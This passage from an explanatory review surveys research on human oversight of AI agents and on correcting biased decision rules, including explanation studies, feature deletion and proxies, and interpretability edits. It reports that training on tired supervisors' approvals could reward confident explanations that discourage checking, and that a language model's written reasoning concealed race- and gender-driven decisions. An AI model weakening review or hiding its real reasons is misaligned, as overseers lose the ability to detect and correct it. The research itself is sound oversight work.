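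One robot handed over every decision above 3.5, and the other handed over only those above 5.0. The researchers chose these thresholds because the people who had rated the situations became uncomfortable, on balance, with a robot deciding at about 4.2. For the same victim at different times, the robots would act as follows:

| Minutes until collapse | Predicted sensitivity | Robot with threshold 3.5 | Robot with threshold 5.0 |
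|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.49 | Decides itself | Decides itself |
| 40 | 3.99 | Hands over | Decides itself |
| 10 | 5.49 | Hands over | Hands over |

For this victim, the robots differ only from about 50 to 20 minutes before the collapse, which is three minutes of real time at the game's speed.

### Contributions and consequences

Every message described the situation and the options, gave the predicted sensitivity, and identified who would decide. Some participants saw only this information, and others also saw a SHAP chart for the predicted sensitivity. The rest saw possible good and bad consequences of each option, such as what might happen to the victim or the firefighters.

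People who saw SHAP contributions overrode the robots' allocations about as often as people who saw nothing extra. People who saw consequences overrode them significantly more often, mainly by taking over decisions themselves. The difference was clearest with the more autonomous robot and grew above a sensitivity of 4.1, near the point where the earlier raters became uncomfortable. The other two groups took over highly sensitive decisions no more often than mildly sensitive ones.

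This pattern suggests that consequences helped people choose when to step in, although the overall association between explanations and interventions was weak (Cramér's V = 0.086, on a scale from 0 to 1). It is hard to judge how many of the extra interventions were right, because there is no correct answer to who should make a moral decision. The researchers also wrote the consequences by hand, knowing how the game worked. A real robot would have to predict them, and a biased robot might predict them badly for the people it neglects.

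People often let the robot proceed even when there were consequences. Across all three groups, participants took over an average of only 27% of the decisions that the more autonomous robot kept despite a sensitivity of 4.2 or higher. Verhagen and colleagues also scored each participant's meaningful control by the weakest of five components, which included involvement and the quality of their interventions. Understanding of the robot was most often the weakest component, and none of the explanations significantly improved the overall score.

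### Failing to notice the difference between the robots

The more autonomous robot gave humans 18.58% of the decisions, and the other gave them 70.62%. When the researchers asked afterwards what differences people had observed between the robots, only 38 of the 72 (52.78%) had noticed this one. Of those 38, 22 preferred the robot that involved them more, 11 preferred the other, and five had no preference.

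The difference was 52 percentage points and directly affected how much work participants had to do. A social bias would usually be harder to notice. The loan model's acceptance rates for women and men differed by only 20 points, and the people it disadvantaged were not the ones supervising it. But participants had to compare one session with an earlier one, whereas a bias against some victims would appear within a single session. Nobody had asked them beforehand to look for differences, and most teams rescued everyone whichever robot they had, so their results didn't reveal the difference either.

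In Verhagen and colleagues' experiment, the map icons distinguished older from younger victims and women from men, but none of the robots' four formulas used age or gender. The experiment therefore shows how easily people miss a large difference in an agent's behaviour, but not how often they would miss discrimination.

The SHAP charts also left out the only difference between the robots, which was the threshold. Both robots used the same formulas, so in the same situation their charts were identical, with bars leading to the same 3.99. The threshold was not an input and had no bar, so a participant could work it out only by remembering which predictions had led to a handover. The researchers could instead have applied SHAP to the allocation, coded as 1 for the human and 0 for the robot. Over the decisions in the experiment, the two baselines would then have been about 0.71 and 0.19, and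 anyone who compared them would have seen that the robots differed.

A social bias could also go unnoticed if the attributions explain only a score and not the decision based on it. Suppose a lender calculates a fair risk score and then applies a stricter cut-off to women. A chart of the score's attributions would have no bar for gender, even if it were accurate. An overseer needs attributions for the final decision to find the bias.

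### Minecraft and the cost of paying attention

The firefighting participants mainly supervised, but people in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2021) had a demanding task of their own. "Ad hoc" means that the teammates have not worked together before. The human built an 89-piece house in the video game Minecraft while a robot gathered materials and crafted parts. The two could share items through a chest, but the human couldn't talk to the robot.

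The robot used two small decision trees, one to infer what the human was doing and the other to choose the robot's next action based on that inference. Participants saw no explanation, a short status text with the trees' current outputs, or the trees themselves with the active branches highlighted. The trees were the robot's actual decision rule, so they included anything a feature attribution might have missed.

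In the first study, 48 people watched recorded play that stopped every two minutes for questions. Both explanations helped them understand how the robot made decisions, and the trees also helped them predict what it would do next. Neither explanation improved their knowledge of what was happening, which they could already see on the screen.

In the second study, 30 people built the house with the robot under all three conditions. The researchers classed 17 of them as experts and 13 as novices, based on how fast each person built alone. Novices finished faster with the status text than with no explanation, but the trees did not speed them up. Experts were slower with explanations than without. They were also slower when the display included information from both trees than when it covered only the robot's choice of action.

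The most likely reason is that reading the trees takes attention away from building. People who only watched could use the trees to predict what the robot would do, but the trees didn't make people who also had to work any faster. Experts may have had the least to gain, because the robot behaved much as an experienced player would expect. However, the researchers had tuned the robot to be helpful, so there was no fault to find. Experts supervising a biased robot might accept a slower mission to catch its errors, but this experiment can't show whether the trees would help them do so.

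Participants' impressions poorly reflected these drawbacks. Both novices and experts rated the robot with visible trees as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot without explanations, although the trees made neither group faster.

### Explanations from a learned policy

Developers had written the Minecraft robot's rule by hand, but the agent in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) had learned its policy. The study tested the agent's explanations in Overcooked-AI, a game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen and score points by serving onion soup. The upper level of the policy chose one of 12 subtasks, such as picking up an onion, and the lower level chose the movements to carry it out. The explanation consisted only of the current subtask.

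In a pilot, announcing the subtask at every step overwhelmed people, so the researchers limited announcements to at most one every six seconds, at moments such as when the human stood in the agent's way. The 38 participants then played four 80-second rounds. Fourteen received no explanations, 14 saw them as text at the bottom of the screen, and 10 heard them in a synthetic voice.

Neither format significantly improved performance. People with explanations averaged 114 points, compared with 125 for people without them, but improved faster, by 9.3 points per round compared with 4.6. Both differences could be due to chance. Judging from the averages and slopes, people with explanations began about 18 points behind and had nearly caught up by the last round, so their faster improvement, if real, may partly have been recovery from a slow start.

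Several people overlooked the text explanations. One participant, who had been watching the middle of the screen, noticed them only in the fourth round. Spoken explanations were hard to miss, but people who heard them rated their bond with the agent lower, at 3.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.3 for text and 4.7 for no explanation. The quality of the synthetic voice may have contributed, since it varied between participants' computers.

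Fernandes and Sardinha suspect another cause. The agent chose its subtask again at every step, so it could announce that it was fetching an onion and then do something else a moment later. The announcement was accurate when the agent made it, but people took it as a commitment. One participant who noticed the mismatch began to watch the agent's actions and pay less attention to its messages. This is a sensible response for a supervisor, but it loses the main advantage of an explanation, which is a warning before the agent acts.

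Feature attributions would have the same limitation in this game. They could show which inputs led the agent to choose the onion at one moment, but not whether it would still choose it a second later. Participants also wanted to influence the agent, and one complained that they could not tell it to act differently.

### Studying the agent beforehand

Explaining an agent before a task starts can save people's attention during the task. In *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025) argue that people may not be able to read an explanation of each state in real time and immediately decide whether to take over. They instead show people a summary made of recorded episodes.

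They tested this with a simulated car that drove well in three lanes of a highway but relied on a single action in the leftmost lane, either speeding up or slowing down. An algorithm searched for sets of five episodes that best represented the car's behaviour. It trained a small model on each set and scored the set by how well that model predicted the car's actions in other episodes. People then saw either a high-scoring or a low-scoring summary.

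Afterwards, the 160 participants viewed pairs of paused driving scenes and chose the one in which they would take control. Those who had seen a high-scoring summary chose better (p = 0.02) and were more likely to recognise that they needed to intervene in the left lane. This is encouraging for oversight because the fault was systematic and people had to work out where it occurred. A similar summary for a rescue robot might include several missions in which it reached older victims late.

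However, participants judged paused scenes rather than supervising a moving car. The experiment also had no group without a summary, so it shows that a good summary is better than a poor one, but not how much either helps. In an earlier pilot, crashes dominated people's impressions and drew attention away from speed and lane changes. A summary with one dramatic accident could distract people from a less obvious bias that affects many more cases.

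### Blaming the wrong agent

When several agents contribute to a result, a supervisor who sees that something has gone wrong still has to find out which one was responsible. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied this with a naval strategy game. Participants commanded five aircraft, which they could use to defend their own carrier or attack the enemy's. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send to defence, and another how many to send to attack. Participants made one decision a minute for up to seven minutes, and had 30 seconds to make each one. A score display changed during play, but the final result came only after a series of decisions.

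Both advisers were imperfect. Defending late and gradually tended to produce the best scores in these games, but the defence adviser favoured sending several aircraft as soon as the enemy arrived. The timing of attacks mattered less, so participants could have gained most by overriding the defence adviser more often.

The researchers analysed six games from each of 26 people. Many participants delayed their attacks rather than changing their defensive strategy, and they did this significantly more often after bad games than after good ones. After very heavy losses, they also tended to become more cautious, which moved many of them away from the strategy that would have helped. Parakh and Feigh conclude that people blamed the wrong decisions and the wrong adviser for bad results.

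That conclusion rests on what people did, because the researchers had not yet analysed the participants' own explanations. Delaying an attack also keeps aircraft in reserve for defence, so some people may have correctly identified the defence as the problem but chosen an ineffective remedy. The best strategy was the one that scored highest in these games, and the researchers had not proved it optimal.

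Suppose that in a fire rescue, one agent ranks the victims and another plans the routes. If older victims die more often because of the ranking, the supervisor may blame slow routes and replace the wrong agent. Separate attribution charts for the two agents would show why each made its recommendations, but not how much those recommendations contributed to the deaths. Someone could find out by replaying the mission with only one agent's recommendations changed. This is practical in a simulator but hardly possible during a fire.

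### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

These experiments lasted an hour or two, while a real supervisor may work with the same agent for years. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current designs make people worse at oversight the longer they do it. Agents produce more plans, messages and actions than anyone can review, and repeatedly ask for permission to continue. People get used to approving these requests and stop reading them closely. They also do less of the underlying work themselves, so they lose the skills they need to recognise a mistake. The argument builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", that the more an automated system does, the less prepared its operator is to intervene when it fails.

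Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. Developers often treat users' approval as a sign that an agent did well. If tired supervisors keep approving a rescue robot that leaves older victims until last, training on those approvals would reinforce the bias. It could also reward confident, easily skimmed explanations that discourage people from checking. This feedback loop is a prediction that the paper does not demonstrate in a deployed agent.

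Some evidence suggests that people who use agents at work watch them very little. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Most never actively followed an agent's reasoning while it worked. They set limits beforehand, agreed on a plan with the agent, divided the work into small tasks and reviewed the results. During review, many treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done. Several also found code harder to check because they had not written it.

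But a single round of interviews can't show that anyone's oversight got worse over time, and 12 of the developers worked at the same company as the researchers. Passi also co-wrote both papers, so they aren't entirely independent. Skipping live monitoring may be reasonable when tasks are short and the developer can test the code afterwards, though one developer still read and approved every line of code intended for a larger system. A supervisor whose robot ranks victims unfairly has no comparable test.

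Mitchell and colleagues partly agree that better explanations and records will give supervisors what they need. But they argue that explanations only help people who still have the attention and skill to use them, and that an explanation can itself increase misplaced trust. The results from Minecraft and Overcooked-AI support the point about attention, but they don't show that attention declines over months of use.

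The paper proposes changes to both the agent and the supervisor's job. Supervisors could record their own decision before seeing a recommendation. Agents could stop for approval only at important steps and group related actions for review. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff, have people regularly do the task without AI, and assign approvals to someone who doesn't benefit from granting them. They could also insert known errors, as Neely suggested for medical AI, and track how review times and override rates change.

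These remedies are plausible, but the paper does not test them. In the heart-sound study, physicians who formed an opinion before seeing the AI's answer did no better overall. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that users may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance, and that measuring how people review an agent is a form of workplace surveillance. Employees who know that their employer tracks review time can leave a page open for longer.

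A long trial could test the argument. An employer could randomly assign supervisors either to normal working conditions or to a schedule with rotation and regular unaided practice. Over several months, it could insert errors that mostly affect one group of people, and measure how many of these errors supervisors catch and how many sound decisions they reject. If supervisors under normal conditions did as well in the sixth month as in the first, the argument would fail for that system. If they got worse and those on the other schedule did not, the employer would have good reason to change the job as well as the display.

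## Changing the agent's decision rule

Overriding a decision leaves the biased rule in place, so ending the bias requires changing the rule. If the rule is readable, a person can edit it directly. Otherwise, the person tells a training algorithm what is wrong, and the algorithm produces a new rule. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) surveys ways for users to respond to an explanation with feedback that changes the model.

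### Editing a readable rule

A developer can remove the invented rescue agent's age penalty by changing the weight from −2.0 to 0. The edit needs no training data.

The person has to choose the new number, and the attribution chart that exposed the old one doesn't help them choose it. If medical evidence justified a deduction of 0.5 for older victims, a deduction of 0 would also be wrong. Someone who removes the question "Is the victim over 70?" from a decision tree similarly has to choose which of its two branches will apply to everyone. A threshold is simpler to change. Lowering the firefighting robot's threshold from 5.0 to 3.5, for example, would pass more of its moral decisions to the supervisor.

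Some software already lets users make such edits. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes EluciDebug, a system from 2010 in which users change the weights of features, and LearnWithME, a medical system in which users correct explanations by adding constraints. But most learned rules are too large for anyone to edit by hand.

### Teams that edit their agent's decision tree

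In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Munje and colleagues (2024) trained agents with rules small enough to edit. The agents played Overcooked-AI, a game in which two cooks make soup together. Each agent followed a decision tree of yes-or-no tests about the kitchen, such as what each cook was holding. Each path through the tree ended in probabilities for actions such as fetching an onion. After the researchers removed redundant branches, the tree had two end points in one of the two kitchens and three in the other.

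The 50 participants, aged 18 to 32, played four rounds in each kitchen. The researchers assigned ten people to each of five conditions:

- People could edit the tree between rounds. They could add or remove questions and change the actions or their probabilities, up to a limit of 16 end points.
- The agent retrained itself for five minutes between rounds, using the person's recent play, and then displayed its new tree.
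- The tree stayed the same, and people could see it.
- The tree stayed the same, and people could not see it.
- The agent was a fixed neural network, trained with many different partners.

In one kitchen, a barrier forced the cooks to pass each other ingredients and plates. In the other, they could work separately, but soups with mixed ingredients earned more, which encouraged cooperation.

In the kitchen without the barrier, people who edited the tree had significantly higher best scores than people in the other three tree conditions and improved significantly over the four rounds. People whose agent retrained itself also improved. People who saw a fixed tree did not do measurably better than people who couldn't see the tree, so the explanation helped only people who could act on it.

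In the kitchen with the barrier, editing brought no significant advantage. The editors' scores fell after the first round and then began to recover, possibly because people were still working out a strategy. Teams with the neural network scored significantly higher there than teams in all four tree conditions. The network had started well ahead, averaging 403 points in simulations to the tree's 315. Still, several editors outscored everyone in the network group in the last two rounds. In the kitchen without the barrier, teams in all five conditions scored well below the 408 points that two simple hand-written agents earned by cooperating.

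The benefits were uneven. In the kitchen without the barrier, people who were familiar with decision trees improved more. In the other kitchen, conscientious people tended to improve faster, but this result was not statistically significant. Ratings of the editing interface averaged 58, with a standard deviation of 28. Many people rated it above 75 and others below 35.

These participants could use a score to judge whether an edit had worked. Someone correcting a social bias may have no such signal, because a robot that neglects older victims can still complete its missions quickly. Paleja and colleagues also did not ask anyone to look for unfairness, so their results show that some people can improve a readable rule, but not that they would make it fairer.

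### Deleting a feature

If nobody can edit the rule, the obvious remedy is to delete the offending feature from the data and retrain the model, but this can fail if a proxy for that feature remains.

Suppose that 80% of rescue victims over 70 walk with a stick, compared with 10% of the others, and that severity and distance are unrelated to age or sticks. The developers delete age, add the stick as an input, and refit the rule to the scores the old agent gave. Of every 100 victims, 30 are over 70, and 24 of those have a stick. Seven of the 70 younger victims also have one. The old scores therefore contain this pattern:

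| | Victims per 100 | Of these, over 70 | Average age penalty in the old scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a stick | 31 | 24 (77%) | −1.55 |
| Without a stick | 69 | 6 (9%) | −0.17 |

The refitted rule can't use age, so it assigns the difference between the two rows to the stick:

weight of the stick = −1.55 − (−0.17) ≈ −1.37

Sticks are 70 percentage points more common among older victims, so the average gap between the age groups is now

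1.37 × (0.8 − 0.1) ≈ 0.96

Almost half of the original 2.0-point gap remains, although the rule no longer contains age. Older victims without a stick now avoid the penalty, while younger victims with a stick lose 1.37 points that they did not lose before.

When age is deleted from a linear rule like this one, the share of the gap that remains equals the share of the variation in age that the other inputs can predict. The correlation between age group and stick is about 0.69, which squares to 0.48, so about 48% of the gap remains. If the developers also left in pension status and date of retirement, the other inputs might predict age almost perfectly, and deleting age would barely reduce the gap.

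The bias survives because the developers fitted the new rule to biased scores. They could add 2.0 points to each older victim's original score before refitting, which would give the stick a weight of 0. Or they could keep age as an input during training, so that the penalty is assigned to age and not to the stick, and then set age's weight to 0. Both fixes require each past victim's age, so an organisation that deletes protected data may no longer be able to correct the bias.

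Language models have the same problem, because they can infer a protected feature from ordinary text. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models anonymised CVs and asked whether to interview each candidate. Some CVs mentioned an alumni group from Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, and others mentioned one from Georgetown or Emory. In a realistic hiring scenario, the models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, even when told not to discriminate. College may signal things other than race, but the bias shrank when the researchers suppressed the models' internal representation of race.

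### Penalising the wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, kept the suspect feature in the data and penalised the model for using it. The human supplies a table of marks, A, with a row for every training case and a column for every input. A mark of 1 means that the input should not matter in that case, and all other entries are 0. Training then looks for the model with the lowest value of this loss:

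loss = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ × gₙⱼ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

- The first term measures wrong answers. For case n, yₙₖ is 1 if k is the correct class and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives to class k. The term is small when the model gives correct classes high probabilities.
- The second term measures wrong reasons. Here gₙⱼ is a gradient, which states how much the sum of the log probabilities would change if input j changed slightly. Multiplying by Aₙⱼ removes every input that the human has not marked.
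- The third term discourages large values among the model's parameters θ, a standard precaution against fitting noise.
- λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

For a logistic regression such as the loan model, the gradient for gender is the gender weight × (1 − 2p), where p is the predicted probability of repayment on time. With a weight of −2 and a p of 0.9, the gradient is 1.6 and its square is 2.56. Halving the weight would cut the square to 0.64 at the same p, so the penalty strongly pushes training toward a smaller weight. But the gradient is 0 when p is 0.5, so in a neural network, where the effect of gender can vary between applicants, the penalty has little direct effect on borderline cases.

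Developers normally set the strength of a penalty by checking accuracy on held-out data, but those data usually contain the same bias as the training data. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising the penalty's strength, λ₁, until the first two terms of the loss are about equal. In their tests, a λ₁ ten times too large or too small made little difference, but a far larger value reduced the model's accuracy to chance.

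They tested the method on images of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 55% of the test images right, compared with 96% on images without squares. Marking the squares as irrelevant brought accuracy back to about 96%. In a simpler task with coloured images, marking about 1,000 examples (5% of the data) was enough to switch the model from one rule to another. When every training batch included marked examples, 50 were enough.

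Ross and colleagues preferred a penalty to deletion because human marks may be imprecise and a feature may be irrelevant in only some cases. But a penalty doesn't solve the proxy problem. In the rescue example, a strong penalty on age would push its weight towards 0, and fitting the old scores would push the weight of the stick towards −1.37, just as deletion did. To prevent this, the reviewer would have to mark the stick as well.

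For users who don't know what to mark, Ross and colleagues proposed training a series of models. Training penalizes each new model for using the inputs that earlier ones relied on most, and an expert chooses among the results. On the digits, the second model ignored the squares well enough to restore normal accuracy.

### Better explanations without better decisions

Later work tried to make the penalty more reliable. A gradient describes the model only very close to one case, so a model can have small gradients at the training cases and still rely on the marked feature elsewhere. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) therefore penalises attributions throughout a region around each training case. This raised accuracy by an average of 6 percentage points over earlier methods, and marking 20% of the training cases was enough to counter shortcuts.

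In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) compared penalties on attributions with methods that change the training images. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added shortcuts that revealed the type of clothing during training: a coloured patch, a matching background or a colour cast over the whole image. The most successful of the methods that change the images also trained the model on copies that showed only the clothing.

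The attribution penalties raised the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average. But when the shortcuts no longer predicted the answer, they improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points, while training on the clothing alone improved it by up to 4.8 points. This training worked best for patches and backgrounds, which the researchers could cut away, and less well for the colour cast, which also covered the clothing. Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on test images without the shortcut, so a developer who lacked such images might see smaller gains.

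A penalty on attributions directly rewards explanations that look better. If a reviewer marks gender as irrelevant and its bar then disappears from the attribution chart, this may be partly because the training shaped the chart. The reviewer needs evidence from the agent's decisions to know whether the bias is gone.

### Turning corrections into new training cases

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, had already developed a way to correct the training data instead of the attributions. Their method, CAIPI, works in a loop:

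1. The algorithm selects a case, usually one on which the model is uncertain, and shows the user the prediction and a LIME explanation.
2. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the right answer. If it is right for the wrong reason, the user marks the features that should not have counted.
3. For each marked feature, the algorithm makes copies of the case with a different value for that feature and the same answer.
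4. The algorithm adds the copies to the training data, retrains the model and selects another case.

Suppose a loan model correctly predicts that a woman will repay late but relies on her gender to do so. If the user marks gender, the algorithm adds a training example of a man with the same finances who also repays late. With enough of these examples, gender stops predicting repayment in the training data.

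Teso and Kersting tested the copies on images of clothing with misleading squares in the corners. Accuracy rose from 48% without corrections to 82% with one corrected copy of every training image. With more copies, it passed the 85% that the gradient penalty achieved. No person made these corrections. The researchers assumed that the user would find every misleading feature and never mark a useful one. In another test, corrections had little effect on one type of model because it could not easily represent the simple rule they were meant to teach.

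Adding copies with the age group switched doesn't remove proxies either. If the developers did this for every past rescue victim and gave each copy the original's score, the refitted rule would give age a weight of 0 but the stick a weight of −1.37.

A study with 17 students shows how much people rely on explanations to judge whether a model has learned the correct rule. The students watched a model learn to classify simple images. Without explanations, 35% believed it had learned the rule. The share was 65% when they saw explanations that came to highlight the right pixels and 12% when the explanations did not, although the model's predictions were the same each time. Relying on explanations this way is sensible if they are accurate, but it would mislead people if training had improved the explanations more than the model's behaviour.

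*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2026) compared CAIPI with Ross and colleagues' penalty in models that classify people in photographs as male or female. The study used outlines of the people in place of human feedback and treated everything outside them as irrelevant. The CAIPI setting that best focused the heatmaps on people raised the heatmaps' overlap with the outlines from 0.32 to 0.50 (on a scale from 0 to 1), but lowered accuracy from 74.6% to 66.1%. A milder CAIPI setting raised accuracy slightly, to 75.4%. All four versions of the penalty reduced accuracy.

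Satriani and colleagues report that the methods also reduced gender bias, but the evidence for this is weak. Of the original model's errors on 257 test images, 46% were on men and 54% on women. That is about 30 errors for men and 35 for women, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The outlines also included clothing, so the feedback could not discourage a model from relying on stereotyped clothes.

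### Switching off features inside a language model

A reviewer can mark a square in an image or a gender field in a loan application, but in a biography dozens of words may indicate gender. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) therefore let a person judge features inside the language model. They used sparse autoencoders, additional neural networks that break down the model's internal activity into a large number of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as language associated with women.

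Their correction method, SHIFT, first attributes a classifier's performance to these features. A person looks at the texts that activate each influential feature most strongly and decides whether the feature is relevant to the task. SHIFT then sets the irrelevant features to zero. The developers can then retrain the classifier on its original data, which helps it make better use of the remaining features.

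Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the answer perfectly. They found 67 influential features and judged 55 of them irrelevant. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the test with larger models. The table combines results from both papers:

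| Language model and method | Right profession | Answer matches gender | Right profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, uncorrected | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Pythia-70M, SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Pythia-70M, SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, uncorrected | 70.8% | 78.2% | 23.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, SHIFT | 77.1% | 52.8% | 67.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, SHIFT and retraining | 96.0% | 51.3% | 90.3% |
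| Gemma-2-9B, simple baseline | 95.0% | 50.5% | 91.0% |

The middle column should be close to 50%, which would mean the answers no longer follow gender. SHIFT achieved this for both models. Retraining on the biased data did not bring the bias back, presumably because the reviewers had switched off so many gender-related features that few proxies remained. Switching off features was not enough for the larger model, Gemma-2-2B, whose accuracy for the worst group was 43.7% before retraining and 92.4% after it.

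The simple baseline in the last row, which uses a small number of the autoencoder's features, did about as well as SHIFT with retraining. Yin and colleagues also developed a faster way to find the influential features, which took 107 seconds for Gemma-2-9B instead of 908 and led to similar accuracy. These times don't include the time people spend judging dozens of features.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human judge with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model's agreement with human labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.44 for gender-related features and 0.58 for profession-related ones, even after the researchers adjusted its instructions to improve agreement. It often missed connections that people saw. Better autoencoders may also help. In *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024),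 autoencoders specialised in rare concepts raised accuracy for the worst group from 76.0% to 88.5%, but software chose the features using gender labels, and nobody judged their relevance.

Karvonen and Marks did without a reviewer of individual features. They took texts that differed in the race or gender of the people described and calculated the average difference in the model's internal activity. This gave them a direction, u, that represents the protected feature. While the model runs, their method changes its activity v to

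v − (v · u − b) × u

The product v · u measures how far the activity lies along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. The edit sets this value to the midpoint for every applicant and leaves the rest of the activity unchanged. It kept differences in interview rates below 2.5 percentage points in all the tests, even those with colleges, which the researchers had not used to find the directions. On a general knowledge test, two models lost less than half a point, while two versions of Gemma-3 lost 1.1 and 3.7 points.

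### Testing a change on fresh cases

A correct change can look like a failure if developers test it on old data. In the experiments by Dembinsky and colleagues, models that relied less on a shortcut often did worse on test images that still contained it. Similarly, a rescue agent without the age penalty will not match the old scores, which include the penalty.

A better test uses cases in which the protected feature is unrelated to the right answer, and reports results for each group separately. The uncorrected Pythia classifier was right 61.9% of the time overall, but only 24.4% for its worst group. For the rescue agent, developers could compare older and younger victims with the same injuries at the same distance, while keeping walking sticks as common in each age group as they are in reality. Switching only each victim's recorded age would miss the 0.96-point gap that comes from the walking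 sticks.

The test cases also need to resemble real use, or a developer could release a biased system without knowing it. Karvonen and Marks confirmed that telling a model not to discriminate almost eliminated bias in simple hiring tests. When they added the company's name, location and a description of its culture, the difference in interview rates for one model, Mistral Small, rose from 2% to 11% in favour of Black candidates. Across all the models and scenarios, differences reached 12% and favoured Black and female candidates.

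Reading a model's written reasoning did not reveal the bias. The researchers examined 63 CVs on which one model's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and the reasoning never mentioned either.

### Who should be able to change the rule

A mistaken change to the rule can harm everyone the system later deals with, which is a reason to restrict who can make changes. But leaving changes entirely to developers also has drawbacks. Ross and colleagues describe a model for pneumonia patients that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. Patients with asthma had done well in the data because they received better care, so using the model to decide who needed care could have been dangerous. A clinician would be more likely than a developer to recognise this error.

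But the people who correct a rule can also build their own bias into it, because all the methods above follow the human's judgement without checking it. A supervisor who thinks older victims should wait can change the age weight from −2.0 to −3.0 as easily as another can change it to 0. A reviewer who considers career breaks a sign of unreliability could leave that feature unmarked and mark the evidence against it as irrelevant. Tests with simulated users don't reveal this risk, because those users mark exactly the right features.

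Even careful reviewers may disagree about what is relevant. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) trained a language model on evidence that people had marked as relevant, and notes that ambiguity in those marks limits how well explanations can match them. In the biographies, for example, a feature for language about caring might reflect a stereotype of women or the work of a nurse. Switching it off would be right in the first case but would discard useful evidence in the second.

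User approval is not a sufficient safeguard. Most participants who reviewed Correll and colleagues' bar-exam model did not notice that it rejected every Black man, so they could not have judged whether a correction had worked.

Dividing the responsibility would be safer. The people who work with the agent could report a suspected bias and the cases that made them suspect it. Someone who knows the field and the law could decide whether the agent can legitimately use the feature, ideally after hearing from the people its decisions affect. Developers could then change the rule, and someone with no stake in the result could test the new version on cases that nobody used to design it. The organisation could keep a record of each change, the reason for it and the previous version of the rule, so that it can reverse mistakes.

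This process is too slow for a supervisor in the middle of a fire. An organisation could let supervisors make temporary changes that give people more control, such as lowering the threshold at which the robot hands over a decision. If such a change were a mistake, it would mainly waste time and attention, although both are scarce during a rescue. Changes to how the robot ranks victims could wait until after the mission, and the supervisor could override individual decisions in the meantime.
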